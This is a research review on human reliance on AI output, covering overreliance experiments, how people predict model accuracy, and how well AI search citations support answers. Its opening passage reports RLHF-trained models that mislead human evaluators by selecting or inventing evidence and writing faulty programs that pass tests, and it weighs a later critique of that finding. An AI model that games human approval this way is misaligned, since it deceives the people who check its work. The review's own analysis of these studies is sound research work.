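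The training made people approve the output more often, by 6.0 and 9.4 percentage points in two versions of the reading task and by 14.3 points in programming, but the share of correct output barely changed. In one reading version, readers accepted 41.0% of wrong answers before the training and 65.1% after it, and their verdicts on the trained model were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than random guessing. In the other, the share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. The share of wrong programs that people accepted rose by 18.3 points. Wen and colleagues report that the trained models picked out or invented supporting evidence, and wrote faulty programs that still passed the students' tests.

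These results have not held up well. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and concluded that major bugs may account for much of the finding. In the programming task, for example, about 35% of the prompts were cut off before they reached the model. A model that can't see the whole problem has little chance of learning to solve it, but it can still learn to give answers that earn approval. They also repeated one of the three experiments, the reading task with a reward learned from the preferences of people who compare chatbots on a public website. With a newer Llama model and the bugs fixed, training appeared to make the answers much more accurate, not more misleading.

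That leaves the other two experiments without a corrected version, and the original figures are a poor guide to how much ordinary chatbot training hides errors. Chandna and colleagues don't, however, dispute the general claim that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. The programming experiment tested that claim only indirectly, because it rewarded the model when its program passed the two easiest tests for each problem, rather than when people approved of the program. The researchers chose this stand-in for human approval because the students mostly wrote a few simple tests themselves.

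### Adopting wrong advice

An unnoticed error does no harm if the person ignores the answer. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, recorded what people did when a chatbot gave them a wrong answer. They used seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each question has a wrong answer that springs to mind. In the original test's best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

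In the first experiment, 359 people answered the questions in a laboratory, 121 of them without any AI. The other 238 could use a chat window running GPT-4o next to each question. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random for each question, with a short explanation.

Participants opened the chat on slightly more than half of the questions. When they did, they followed correct advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time. Including the questions on which they never opened the chat, they followed wrong advice on about 42% of the questions for which the chatbot gave or would have given it.

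People without AI got 45.8% of the questions right. Those with the chat window got 71.0% right when the chatbot was set to be correct and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. The wrong advice therefore lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points, much less than the 79.8% might suggest. One reason is that people often left the chat closed. If a closed chat made no difference, accuracy fell by about 27 points on the questions where people opened it. The other reason is that many people would have given the chatbot's wrong answer anyway.

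Following this chatbot was also a reasonable policy. It was right half of the time, slightly more often than people working alone, and users had no obvious way to tell when it was wrong. Averaged over right and wrong advice, people with the chat window got about 51% of the questions right, compared with 45.8% for people working alone.

Shaw and Nave call this behaviour "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt the AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of using their own intuition and reasoning. They recorded whether people opened the chat and which answers they submitted, but not how hard they thought. Their data therefore can't distinguish someone who read the explanation carefully and found it convincing from someone who copied the answer. People rejected wrong advice almost three times as often as correct advice (20.2% against 7.3%), so at least some of them were checking.

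### Time limits, pay and feedback

Two further experiments varied the conditions. Almost all participants had the chat window for every question except one, which was placed at random and served as a baseline without AI.

| | Followed correct advice | Followed wrong advice | Correct on the question without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 46.9% |
| Experiment 2, 30 seconds per question | 67.4% | 72.3% | 32.6% |
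| Experiment 3, no pay for accuracy or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 42.4% |
| Experiment 3, pay for accuracy and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 64.2% |

In the second experiment, which had 485 participants, the 30-second limit lowered scores by 13 or 14 points whether or not people had AI. The researchers counted a question as wrong if the time ran out. The limit seems to have made people follow correct advice less often without making them warier of wrong advice. But the difference between the two effects was not statistically significant, so the experiment gives no reliable evidence that people choose less carefully between good and bad advice when they are in a hurry.

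The third experiment had 450 participants. Half of them earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and found out after every question whether they had been right. They rejected wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the other half. They also followed correct advice slightly more often, so they were better at telling the two apart rather than just more suspicious of all advice.

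Even so, when the paid group consulted the chatbot and its advice was wrong, they followed it more than half of the time. The experiment can't separate the effects of money and feedback, because the same people received both. The feedback may have mattered more, since it let participants discover that the chatbot made mistakes.

Paid participants got 64.2% right on the question without AI and 63.3% on the questions with it, so the chatbot's good and bad advice roughly cancelled out. Unpaid participants got 42.4% right without it and 49.6% with it. An assistant that is right half of the time helps people who would otherwise do worse than that, but not people who try hard enough to do better.

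### Giving up "I don't know"

The people in these experiments had to give an answer, but outside a laboratory, someone who isn't sure can leave a question open. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether access to a chatbot makes people less willing to leave questions open. They ran five experiments, four of them preregistered and one a direct replication, with 3,132 people.

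Everyone answered the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham* or the vehicle that Monica drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*. The researchers chose details that people rarely write about online, so that a model trained mostly on online text would probably make up an answer. Step 3.5 Flash, which supplied the advice, almost always got them wrong. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash often answered correctly, though all three got Monica's vehicle wrong.

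In Experiments 1a, 1b, 2 and 3, participants with access to AI could ask for advice on each question. Step 3.5 Flash answered live in Experiment 1a but failed to respond to about 10% of requests, so the later experiments used answers it had already given. In Experiment 4, the advice appeared automatically, like the summary at the top of a page of search results. Some participants in Experiments 2, 3 and 4 gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money if they didn't answer.

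| Study | Money at stake | "I don't know", without AI | "I don't know", with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | 36% | 6% | not reported | not reported |
| 1b | No | 44% | 3% | not reported | not reported |
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
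| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

With AI, people almost stopped answering "I don't know", whether or not they had asked for the advice. The "I don't know" figures include blank responses and random typing, while a tentative guess such as "green?" counts as an answer. Without money at stake, the share of correct answers in the last three experiments also fell, from 27.5% to 9.2% with AI. If people had used the chatbot only for questions they couldn't answer, wrong advice would have turned "I don't know" into an error without reducing correct answers, so people also gave up answers that they knew or would have guessed.

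Study 2 asked participants how confident they were in each answer, from 0 to 100. Without AI or money at stake, their average confidence was 29.6 and 28% of their responses were correct. With AI, their average confidence was 75.9 and 10% were correct. The scale isn't strictly a probability, but people who worked alone had a good idea of how little they knew, and a single wrong suggestion per question was enough to make people overconfident.

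Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that money would make people say "I don't know" more often, but that access to AI would weaken the effect. The second prediction was wrong, since money raised the rate in Study 3 by a few points, about equally with and without AI. Money also led people with AI to give more correct answers and ask for advice less often. In Study 2, they asked an average of 4.93 times out of six with money and 5.44 without it. In Study 3, the averages were 4.53 and 5.27.

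People with AI still lost a lot by answering. When a correct answer earns 10 cents and a wrong one costs 10 cents, answering pays only if the chance of being right is above half. In Study 3, people without AI who had money at stake answered 27% of the questions correctly, answered 32% incorrectly and skipped the rest, which works out to a loss of about 3 cents over the six questions. People with AI answered 16% correctly and 76% incorrectly, a loss of about 36 cents.

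The researchers argue that this can't be sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the advice was nearly always wrong. But the participants didn't know that. Someone whose chatbot has usually been right about films has good reason to believe it about the colour of a uniform, and a confidence of 76 could be reasonable for the chatbots that person normally uses. If the advice is good, it is also right to answer instead of saying "I don't know". As Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge, nobody has tested whether advice that is usually correct reduces "I don't know" answers as much.

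A stronger reading is that people didn't treat such a specific question as a warning sign. Nothing in the advice showed whether the model had any source for what Monica drives. A careful user might have asked how a chatbot could know that, but few participants seem to have done so.

### What staged errors can show

Both teams controlled when the chatbot was wrong, which is the only practical way to collect many observations of people facing errors. They also randomly assigned access to AI or the type of advice, so the results are good evidence that wrong advice causes people to give wrong answers. But the experiments measure what people do when the model is wrong. How often people end up with a false belief also depends on how often it errs, so Rathi and colleagues multiplied the reliance rate by the error rate.

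If people adopt 80% of the wrong answers they see, they will adopt an error in 40% of cases with a chatbot that is wrong half the time, and in 4% of cases with one that is wrong 5% of the time. Neither team's experiments measure how often chatbots are wrong in ordinary use. Shaw and Nave used hidden instructions to produce the errors, and the film questions were used because one model fails on them.

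The overreliance rate may not carry over to ordinary use either. People who keep catching a chatbot's mistakes should become warier, and people who rarely see one may stop looking, so a rate measured with a chatbot that is wrong half the time could be too low for one that is almost always right. The rate could also be too high, because participants had little reason to care about the colour of a cartoon turtle, and someone choosing a treatment or signing a contract might check more. The kind of error also matters, since a tempting wrong answer to a reasoning puzzle matches the reader's own first guess and is about the hardest kind to catch, while other errors may look odd to anyone who knows a little about the subject.

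People outside the laboratory can also look things up. Marcoccia and colleagues didn't record whether participants who rejected the advice consulted another source, so the rise in correct answers when money was at stake might come from more searching as well as more independent thinking.

### What people say and what they do

People who say they trust AI more do rely on it more. In the first experiment by Shaw and Nave, participants who scored one standard deviation higher on a three-item questionnaire about trust in AI opened the chat more often, and once they had, their odds of following wrong advice were about three and a half times as high. But participants filled in the questionnaire after answering the experiment's questions. Some may have reported trusting AI because they had just relied on it, so the correlation doesn't show that trust came first.

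People's own reports are much less useful for telling when they are going wrong. In the third experiment, participants rated their confidence in each answer. When they had AI, their confidence didn't differ significantly between questions where the chatbot was set to be right and questions where it was set to be wrong, although they got 74.4% of the first kind correct and only 37.7% of the second. The ratings were still somewhat informative, since across all the questions with AI, an answer rated ten points higher had 22% better odds of being correct.

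Behaviour can also change while stated confidence stays the same. In Study 2 of the film experiments, putting money at stake led people with AI to ask for less advice and to get 17% of the questions right instead of 10%. Their average confidence was 73.5 with the money and 75.9 without it, which is not a significant difference.

Seeing a language model's reasoning made people trust it more and draw less on knowledge that the model didn't have, according to *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025). In this preregistered experiment, 752 people acted as hiring managers and screened résumés with help from a model that displayed no reasoning, a little or a lot.

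Palod and colleagues asked participants whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. Participants found the argued explanations helpful 83.0% of the time and the reasoning traces 56.5% of the time, yet they accepted about the same share of answers with each (66.0% and 64.5%). They accepted the answer 86.7% of the time when they found a reasoning trace helpful and 35.6% when they found it unhelpful, but their verdicts were correct less often when they found it helpful (55.8% versus 66.7%).

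## Can people predict which questions a model will get right?

Whether people ask a chatbot a question depends on how well they expect it to answer. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), participants were much more likely to hand a decision to an AI system if they believed it would be right, and this belief predicted their choices better than any other factor, including the system's actual accuracy.

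### Accuracy depends on what people ask

Developers usually report a model's accuracy on a fixed test. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, define accuracy over the questions that people choose to give it:

$$\text{accuracy in use} = \sum_x h(x \mid f)\; t(x, f(x))$$

Here $f$ is the model, $h(x \mid f)$ is the fraction of a user's questions that are $x$, and $t$ is 1 if the model answers $x$ correctly and 0 if it doesn't. The fraction depends on the model because people choose questions after forming an opinion of it. A model can therefore correctly answer every question that another model gets right, plus others, and still be less accurate on the questions users ask it.

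Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user tries both, correctly concludes that the first can do only arithmetic, and gives it ten arithmetic questions, which it gets right. She wrongly concludes that the second can do all mathematics, and gives it ten questions on each of the three subjects. It gets 20 out of 30 right, so its accuracy in use is 67%, compared with 100% for the weaker model.

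If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the second model's 20 right answers and 10 wrong ones are worth the same to her as the weaker model's 10 right ones. If a wrong answer does more harm than that, she would be better off with the weaker model.

### What people infer from a single answer

Vafa and colleagues use the term "human generalisation function" for the way people extend their beliefs from one question to others. To measure it, they asked people recruited online how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then showed each person how a model, which they never named, had answered a different question, and asked for a new estimate. The 16,347 questions came from 79 tasks in two standard tests, MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, and covered subjects such as law, mathematics and logic.

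Most pairs of randomly chosen questions did not change people's estimates. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would, and mostly showed participants those. They collected 18,972 responses in all.

People's inferences followed consistent patterns. On 492 pairs of questions it had not seen, BERT distinguished the pairs that changed people's beliefs from those that didn't with an AUC of 0.81. A simpler method that used only whether the first answer was right and whether both questions came from the same task reached 0.69. BERT predicted that a wrong answer would change people's beliefs 46% of the time, and a right answer 32% of the time.

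People's inferences about what a model can do may be consistent and still be wrong. Llama 2 70B, an open model from 2023, correctly solved an economics problem about how much of an extra $100 in income a household spends if it saves $10. People who saw this became more confident that the model could calculate (−8 × 1 × −1 + −5) + (−2 − −3 + 1 × −7), but it failed to get the correct answer, −3. The model also correctly tracked which positions three friends played in a football match after they swapped places, then got a nearly identical question wrong.

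The inference about the sum would have been a good one about a person. Suppose 50 out of 100 people can solve the economics problem, and 48 of them can also do the sum, as can 30 of the other 50. A randomly chosen person then has a 78% chance of being able to do the sum, which rises to 96% if she solves the economics problem. Now suppose a model also gets 78% of such sums right, but its success on them is unrelated to whether it can solve economics problems. A reader who sees it solve the economics problem should keep the estimate at 78%, and one who raises it to 96% overtrusts the model by 18 percentage points.

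### Why GPT-4 scored worst when mistakes were costly

Vafa and colleagues then compared the beliefs with the actual performance of eight models. They didn't ask people about each model, but used BERT to estimate what people would believe after seeing one answer. If $b$ is the estimated belief that the model will get a question right, and $y$ is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't, the score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum \bigl[\,y\,b + \alpha\,(1-y)(1-b)\,\bigr]}{\sum \bigl[\,y + \alpha\,(1-y)\,\bigr]}$$

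The number $\alpha$ is the harm from a wrong answer divided by the benefit of a right one. A person should use the model only if she thinks its chance of being right is above $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$. That threshold is 50% when $\alpha$ is 1, and 99% when $\alpha$ is 99.

| Threshold | Alpaca 7B | Llama 2 70B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.466 | 0.512 | 0.528 | 0.569 |
| 90% | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.397 | 0.408 |
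| 95% | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.386 | 0.386 |
| 99% | 0.392 | 0.381 | 0.382 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 scored best of the eight models at the 50% and 90% thresholds but worst at 99%, where the best score went to Alpaca, a small and much weaker model. The researchers conclude that larger models can create false confidence. In their calculation, a model affects people's beliefs only by getting its first answer right or wrong. GPT-4 gets more first answers right, so people expect more of it, including on the questions it will get wrong.

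The reversal is weaker evidence than it sounds, because chance could account for it. The two scores, 0.379 and 0.392, differ by about one percentage point and come from 500 sampled pairs of questions. When $\alpha$ is 99, wrong answers count for so much that the score is close to the average probability of error people would assign to the questions the model gets wrong. Both scores therefore mean that people would give the model roughly a 60% chance of answering those questions correctly.

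The score also leaves out how many mistakes each model makes, because it divides by the total weight of the right and wrong answers. Suppose one model gets 20% of questions wrong and another gets 50% wrong, and people would rely on 62% of the first model's wrong answers and 61% of the second's. Out of 100 questions, they would rely on about 12 wrong answers from the first model and 31 from the second. The results therefore support the claim that people are no better at predicting where a strong model will fail than where a weak one will, but they don't show that someone with a risky question should choose Alpaca.

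### Judging AI by what people find hard

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, offer an explanation for many of these inferences, which they call human projection. People who want to know how hard a question is for an AI start from how hard it is for a person:

$$\text{perceived difficulty} = \lambda\,\delta_H + (1-\lambda)\,\delta_A$$

Here $\delta_H$ is the question's difficulty for people, $\delta_A$ is its difficulty for the AI, and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is how strongly someone projects. The theory also assumes that people think of an AI as having a single level of ability, so they take a failure on an easy question as a sign of low ability and a success on a hard one as a sign of high ability.

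The August 2023 version of ChatGPT, which used GPT-3.5, was tested on 414 multiple-choice problems from international school mathematics tests. Each problem's difficulty was measured by the share of adults who got it wrong. ChatGPT got 82% right overall, and it failed about a fifth of both the problems people found easy and those they found hard.

Another 911 people estimated the chance that ChatGPT had solved particular problems, with a small payment for accurate estimates. Their average estimate was 80%, almost the same as its real accuracy, because they overtrusted it on easy problems and undertrusted it on hard ones. They gave it about a 90% chance on the easiest problems and 65% on the hardest.

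Participants also saw ChatGPT get one problem right or wrong, then revised their estimate for a different, hard problem. A failure lowered estimates more when the failed problem was easy for people, but only by about 5 percentage points when comparing a problem that 9% of adults fail with one that 77% fail. Difficulty mattered more after successes. Solving a problem that 87% fail raised estimates by about 13 points more than solving one that 7% fail. ChatGPT's results in this experiment had no relation to human difficulty, so projection distorted trust in both cases.

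In a field experiment with Dewey, a chatbot that answers questions about parenting, strange mistakes damaged trust more than understandable ones. About 900 current or expecting parents saw real conversations in which Dewey had misunderstood the question. Half saw mistakes that a person might make, and half saw stranger mistakes that other parents had rated as equally useless. For example, if someone asks which car seat to buy, advice on where to install one is an understandable mistake, while advice on baby food is a strange one.

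The strange mistakes reduced people's trust 75% more than the understandable ones. Afterwards, 39% of people who saw the strange mistakes chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of the others. Only 1.3% and 3.3% of the two groups, or about six and 15 people, went on to use Dewey, so the effect on behaviour is less certain than the effect on trust. Parents had rated most of Dewey's answers as highly useful, so the strange mistakes probably drove some people away from a good tool. But strange mistakes are also safer, because a parent who asks about car seats and gets an answer about baby food will notice the error immediately.

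People react similarly to AI that doesn't use language. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), people rated a system that was supposed to highlight everyone near a railway track. Missing someone who was barely visible lowered its rating by about 30 points, and missing someone easy to see lowered it by about 12 points more.

It is sometimes reasonable to expect models to struggle with the questions that people find hard. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) cites research in which models' performance collapsed as problems became more complex. In such cases, human difficulty may help people predict which questions a model will get right. The mathematics results show that people rely on human difficulty even when it doesn't predict a model's accuracy, but the results don't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

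### Tasks that look alike

Difficulty is only one of the cues that can mislead people. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (first circulated in 2023), Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues report a field experiment in which management consultants worked with GPT-4. AI substantially improved the consultants' work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that appeared similar. The researchers call the boundary between these two kinds of task the jagged frontier. According to Dreyfuss and Raux, the consultants lost productivity when they misjudged which side of the boundary a task was on.

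The consultants were highly trained and doing their own kind of work, so the difficulty of predicting what a model will get right isn't limited to members of the public answering trivia. But the experiment is only indirect evidence about beliefs, because it measured the quality of the work. A consultant could do worse because she wrongly expected GPT-4 to succeed, or because she doubted it and then found its answer persuasive.

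*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) argues that a model can be very good on average and still be hard to use productively, because its errors are concentrated in tasks that users can't identify. If a model always succeeds at nine kinds of task and always fails at a tenth, a user who knows which kind it fails at can do that one herself and never receive a wrong answer. A user who doesn't know has to check everything or accept that 10% of the answers are wrong. Uneven ability is therefore harmful only to the extent that people can't tell which tasks the model fails at.

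People seem to expect an AI's abilities to be more even than they are. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect these abilities to be correlated, and still do after seeing evidence to the contrary. Dreyfuss and Raux show mathematically that someone who assumes that tasks are exactly as hard for an AI as for people, and that an AI has a single overall ability, will never settle on using it for only one of two kinds of task. If it beats people at one, she concludes that it must beat them at the other.

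In one experiment, 117 people could assign each problem to a person or to an AI. People succeeded on 78% of easy problems and 23% of hard ones, while the AI succeeded on 66% of both. The best choice was to use the AI only for hard problems, which gives an average success rate of 72%, compared with 66% for using it on everything and about 50% for never using it.

Some participants were shown an AI called Morgan, with a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them, while others were shown a "black box". After 60 practice problems, 34% of the Morgan group chose the AI for everything, compared with 15% of the black-box group. The black-box group also chose the best division of work more often (73% against 55%). In an earlier sample of 309 people, the black box also made people less likely to use the AI for everything, but no more likely to choose the best division.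 The researchers think that many people in that sample misjudged which problems were hard, so they labelled the problems as grade-school or high-school level for the later sample. There is therefore fairly good evidence that a less human presentation reduces overuse, but the evidence that it leads people to the right division of work comes only from the later, smaller sample.

### Does uneven ability persist?

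GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 are long out of date, and newer models almost certainly no longer make many of the mistakes in these studies. If a model now solves nearly every school mathematics problem, people who still give it a 65% chance of solving the hardest ones undertrust it more than the participants in 2023 did, though a 90% chance for the easiest ones is about right. Vafa and colleagues expected people's inferences to change as they learned more about language models, and recommended collecting the data again.

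*LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) still describes uneven ability as a current problem, and lists several forms of it besides differences between tasks. For example, larger models sometimes do worse than smaller ones on certain tests, and giving a model more steps to reason can lower its accuracy. These findings come from earlier work, so the paper doesn't establish how common each form is in the newest models, but they give reason to doubt that a bigger model or more reasoning always removes the gaps.

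*Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) describes jagged competence as easy to observe but hard to explain, because researchers rarely know which intermediate steps a large model computes. The paper therefore studies a network trained on an artificial task with two parts, where the second part uses sums computed in the first. Learning the second part gave the network only a patchy command of the first, which accounted for some of its failures. If large models learn in a similar way, which this experiment can't establish, then a model's success at a complicated task is poor evidence that it has mastered the simpler steps within it, whereas a person who can do the task usually has mastered them.

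Users have their own rules of thumb. People interviewed for *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025) said that ChatGPT made more errors on highly specific or technical topics, and one participant thought it more reliable on logical or factual questions than on subjective ones. The first rule fits Kalai and colleagues' argument that models guess at facts that appear only once in their training text. The second is riskier because some factual questions, such as a stranger's birthday, are about facts that rare.

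Asking the model whether it can do a task is not a reliable alternative. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) had models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 Python tasks before trying it. Every model overestimated its success rate. The researchers used only models without a reasoning stage, or with that stage switched off, because a model could otherwise have solved the task while reasoning, before giving its estimate.

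## Do citations and links help people judge an answer?

A chatbot that searches the web can link its answer to the pages it used. A reader who doesn't know the subject can open one of them to check a fact she couldn't judge from the answer's wording. This helps only if the page supports the answer and she looks at it.

### How a search assistant attaches its sources

*CITECHOICE* (2026) reproduces the instructions for a research copy of an AI search product such as ChatGPT Search or Perplexity. The model sends queries to a search engine, which returns pages labelled with codes. It then writes an answer from the text of those pages and puts a page's code next to each factual claim. In a commercial product, readers see these codes as links. If the pages don't contain the answer, the model is instructed to state what is missing instead of guessing.

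The model writes each citation code by predicting the next token, as it does the rest of the sentence, so it can attach the wrong page to a claim just as it can get the claim wrong. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) points out that current systems either rely on the model to cite accurately, or fetch pages for it without checking that the links work and that the pages agree with the claims. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) warns against treating the links as a complete record of what the assistant read, because assistants may visit pages that they don't cite.

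### Citation precision and recall

A citation can fail because the page doesn't support the sentence, and a sentence can also have no citation at all. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, defined a measure for each problem:

$$\text{citation recall} = \frac{\text{sentences that their citations fully support}}{\text{sentences that make a claim about the world}}$$

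$$\text{citation precision} = \frac{\text{citations that support their sentence}}{\text{all citations}}$$

For example, suppose an assistant writes four sentences about an imaginary museum and cites five pages.

| Sentence | Pages cited | What the pages contain | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| It opened in 1902 and closed in 1940. | A, B | A gives the opening year and B the closing year | A, B |
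| It owned 3,000 paintings. | C | Nothing about the collection | None |
| A banker founded it. | None | | None |
| Entry was free on Sundays. | D, E | D mentions free Sundays and E describes another museum | D |

The citations fully support two of the four sentences, so recall is 50%. Three of the five citations count, so precision is 60%. Pages A and B each support only half of the first sentence, but both citations count because Liu and colleagues accept partial support when the pages together support the whole sentence and no single page does.

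Neither measure is the same as accuracy. The banker may have founded the museum, although the answer gives no source for that claim. If page D is wrong about free Sundays, the last sentence is false even though its citation supports it.

### How often the sources support the text

In February and March 2023, Liu and colleagues put 1,450 queries to each of four search assistants: Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. Human judges compared the answers with the cited pages. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of the statements (citation recall), and 74.5% of citations supported the statement they were attached to (citation precision). Liu and colleagues expected a source for every statement about the world, even "The Pope is Catholic", so some of the unsupported statements were ones few readers would want to check.

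Other errors were harder to spot. One assistant claimed that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the first direct image of an exoplanet, a planet outside our solar system. The NASA page the assistant cited reported that researchers had used the telescope for the first time to confirm an exoplanet. The page was real and on the right subject, but it didn't support the claim.

The judges also rated how helpful and informative each answer was, and these ratings were higher where citation precision was lower (a correlation of −0.96). Liu and colleagues suggest that some assistants copied or closely paraphrased web pages, which made their citations accurate but their answers less relevant to the question. The correlation is so strong that it probably compares the four assistants' averages, which are too few to establish a general rule. But the result does show that, in early 2023, people couldn't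 assume that the more helpful assistant cited its sources more accurately.

More recent figures are higher, though the researchers measured support differently. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) audited the summaries that a language model writes at the top of Google's search results. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) puts Google's audience at 2.5 billion users a month. Between 13 March and 21 April 2026, Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 searches on trending topics and split the resulting summaries into 98,020 claims. The cited pages didn't support 11.0% of the claims, mostly because they left out the information rather than contradicting it.

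Even if only 11% of claims are unsupported, a much larger share of summaries can contain an unsupported claim. According to WashU (2026), the researchers' university, summaries appeared for 13.7% of the searches, which works out to about 13 claims per summary. If the unsupported claims were spread at random, nearly four out of five summaries would contain at least one. The real share is probably lower, because unsupported claims are likely to cluster in the same summaries. Still, a reader who finds that the source supports one claim can't assume the same about the rest.

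Results vary more for deep research agents, which run many searches and write long reports. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a test in which the share of accurate citations ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. In a harder test it cites, based on 100 tasks from real use of Perplexity, the best system scored 65% for citation quality and 68% for factual accuracy. *Cited but Not Verified* found that deeper searching consistently lowered factual accuracy, while superficial measures of citation quality stayed about the same.

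Wu and colleagues (2025) developed SourceCheckup, a method for testing whether the sources a model cites support its medical statements. According to *When fluency outpaces provenance*, they found that answers with valid links were not always fully supported by the sources, even when the model had retrieved pages before answering.

### Links that lead to the wrong page

In February 2025, Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested whether eight AI search tools could identify the source of a news excerpt. *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, in the *Columbia Journalism Review*, reports the results. The researchers took ten articles from each of 20 publishers, gave every tool an excerpt from each article, and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address, making 1,600 queries in all. They chose excerpts for which a Google search returned the original article among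 the first three results.

The tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly. Perplexity was wrong 37% of the time and Grok 3 94%. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of its 200 articles but expressed doubt in only 15 answers, and it never declined to answer. More than half of the responses from Gemini and Grok 3 contained invented or broken links, and 154 of Grok 3's 200 citations led to an error page. The paid versions, Perplexity Pro and Grok 3, got more answers right than their free versions but also more wrong, because they declined less often.

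These figures don't show how often a news answer is wrong. People seldom ask a chatbot to trace a quotation, some of the publishers blocked the tools from reading their sites, and the researchers ran each query only once. Some of the failures also matter more to publishers than to readers. For example, a link to a copy of the article on Yahoo News deprives the original publisher of a visit, but a reader can still check the text. A broken link is worse for readers because it makes the answer look checkable when it isn't.

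### More accurate answers with less support

Google's AI Overviews have become more accurate, but their links have become less useful for checking them. Oumi, an AI start-up, tested them for the *New York Times* on 4,326 questions with known answers, once in October 2025 and again in February 2026, after Google had replaced its Gemini 2 model with Gemini 3. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that accuracy rose from 85% to 91%, while the share of correct answers that the linked pages didn't fully support rose from 37% to 56%.

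Together, the two results mean that the share of all answers that were both correct and fully supported fell from about 54% to 40%. A person who opened the links would have found confirmation less often with the better model. This may be because a stronger model can answer more questions from its training and depends less on the pages it finds, but Oumi's test can't establish this.

Google objected that the study had "serious holes", as The Indian Express' *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* also reports. The questions came from SimpleQA, a test that OpenAI built from questions that at least one AI model had answered incorrectly. Google argued that the test contains errors and doesn't resemble what people search for. Oumi also used its own AI model to judge whether the pages supported the answers. These objections weaken the absolute figures more than the comparison between the two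 dates, since Oumi used the same questions both times.

Supporting pages may also be poor sources. *Evaluating the Reliability and Accuracy of an AI-Powered Search Engine* examined 540 answers about dietary supplements from Microsoft's Copilot. Of the 3,081 links in them, 72.7% led to sources that the researchers classed as unverified, mostly blogs and other unregulated sites about medicine. Xu and colleagues, however, found that the websites Google's summaries cite have higher credibility scores on average than the ordinary first-page results for the same searches.

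### Do people trust an answer more when it has links?

*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment run in March and April 2024 with 4,927 American adults. Participants read answers to nine questions on topics such as gun control, inflation and vaccines. The researchers had collected the text from Google's AI search feature that January. They randomly assigned people to see the same text as a plain AI answer, an ordinary search result, or an AI answer with one added feature. Participants rated each answer from 1 to 7 for accuracy, believability, bias, completeness and trustworthiness, and the researchers averaged these ratings into a trust score.

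| Compared with the plain AI answer | Trust score | Willingness to share | Seconds on the page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same text as an ordinary search result | +0.043 | +0.141 | −2.5 |
| Links to references | +0.091 | +0.121 | +5.9 |
| Highlighting of well and poorly supported statements | −0.157 | −0.179 | −5.1 |
| Share of users who found it helpful | +0.018 | +0.022 | −1.7 |
| Explanation of how AI search works | −0.011 | +0.011 | −1.3 |

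Links raised trust only slightly. The researchers conclude that people trust AI search less than ordinary search, but the evidence is weak because that difference was even smaller than the effect of links and disappeared in one of their own checks. The low figure for helpfulness ratings combines two opposite effects: some people saw that most users had found the answer helpful, and others saw that few had. Trust was 0.213 lower with the poor ratings than with the good ones.

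Li and Aral then tested whether bad links affected trust. In seven of the nine answers, they replaced one link with a bad one for some readers. Five of the bad links were broken and two led to an irrelevant page. Trust was 0.021 lower with a bad link, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The evidence is weaker for irrelevant links than for broken ones. Only two answers had an irrelevant link, and the estimate for them is too imprecise to rule out a drop as large as the whole gain from having links.

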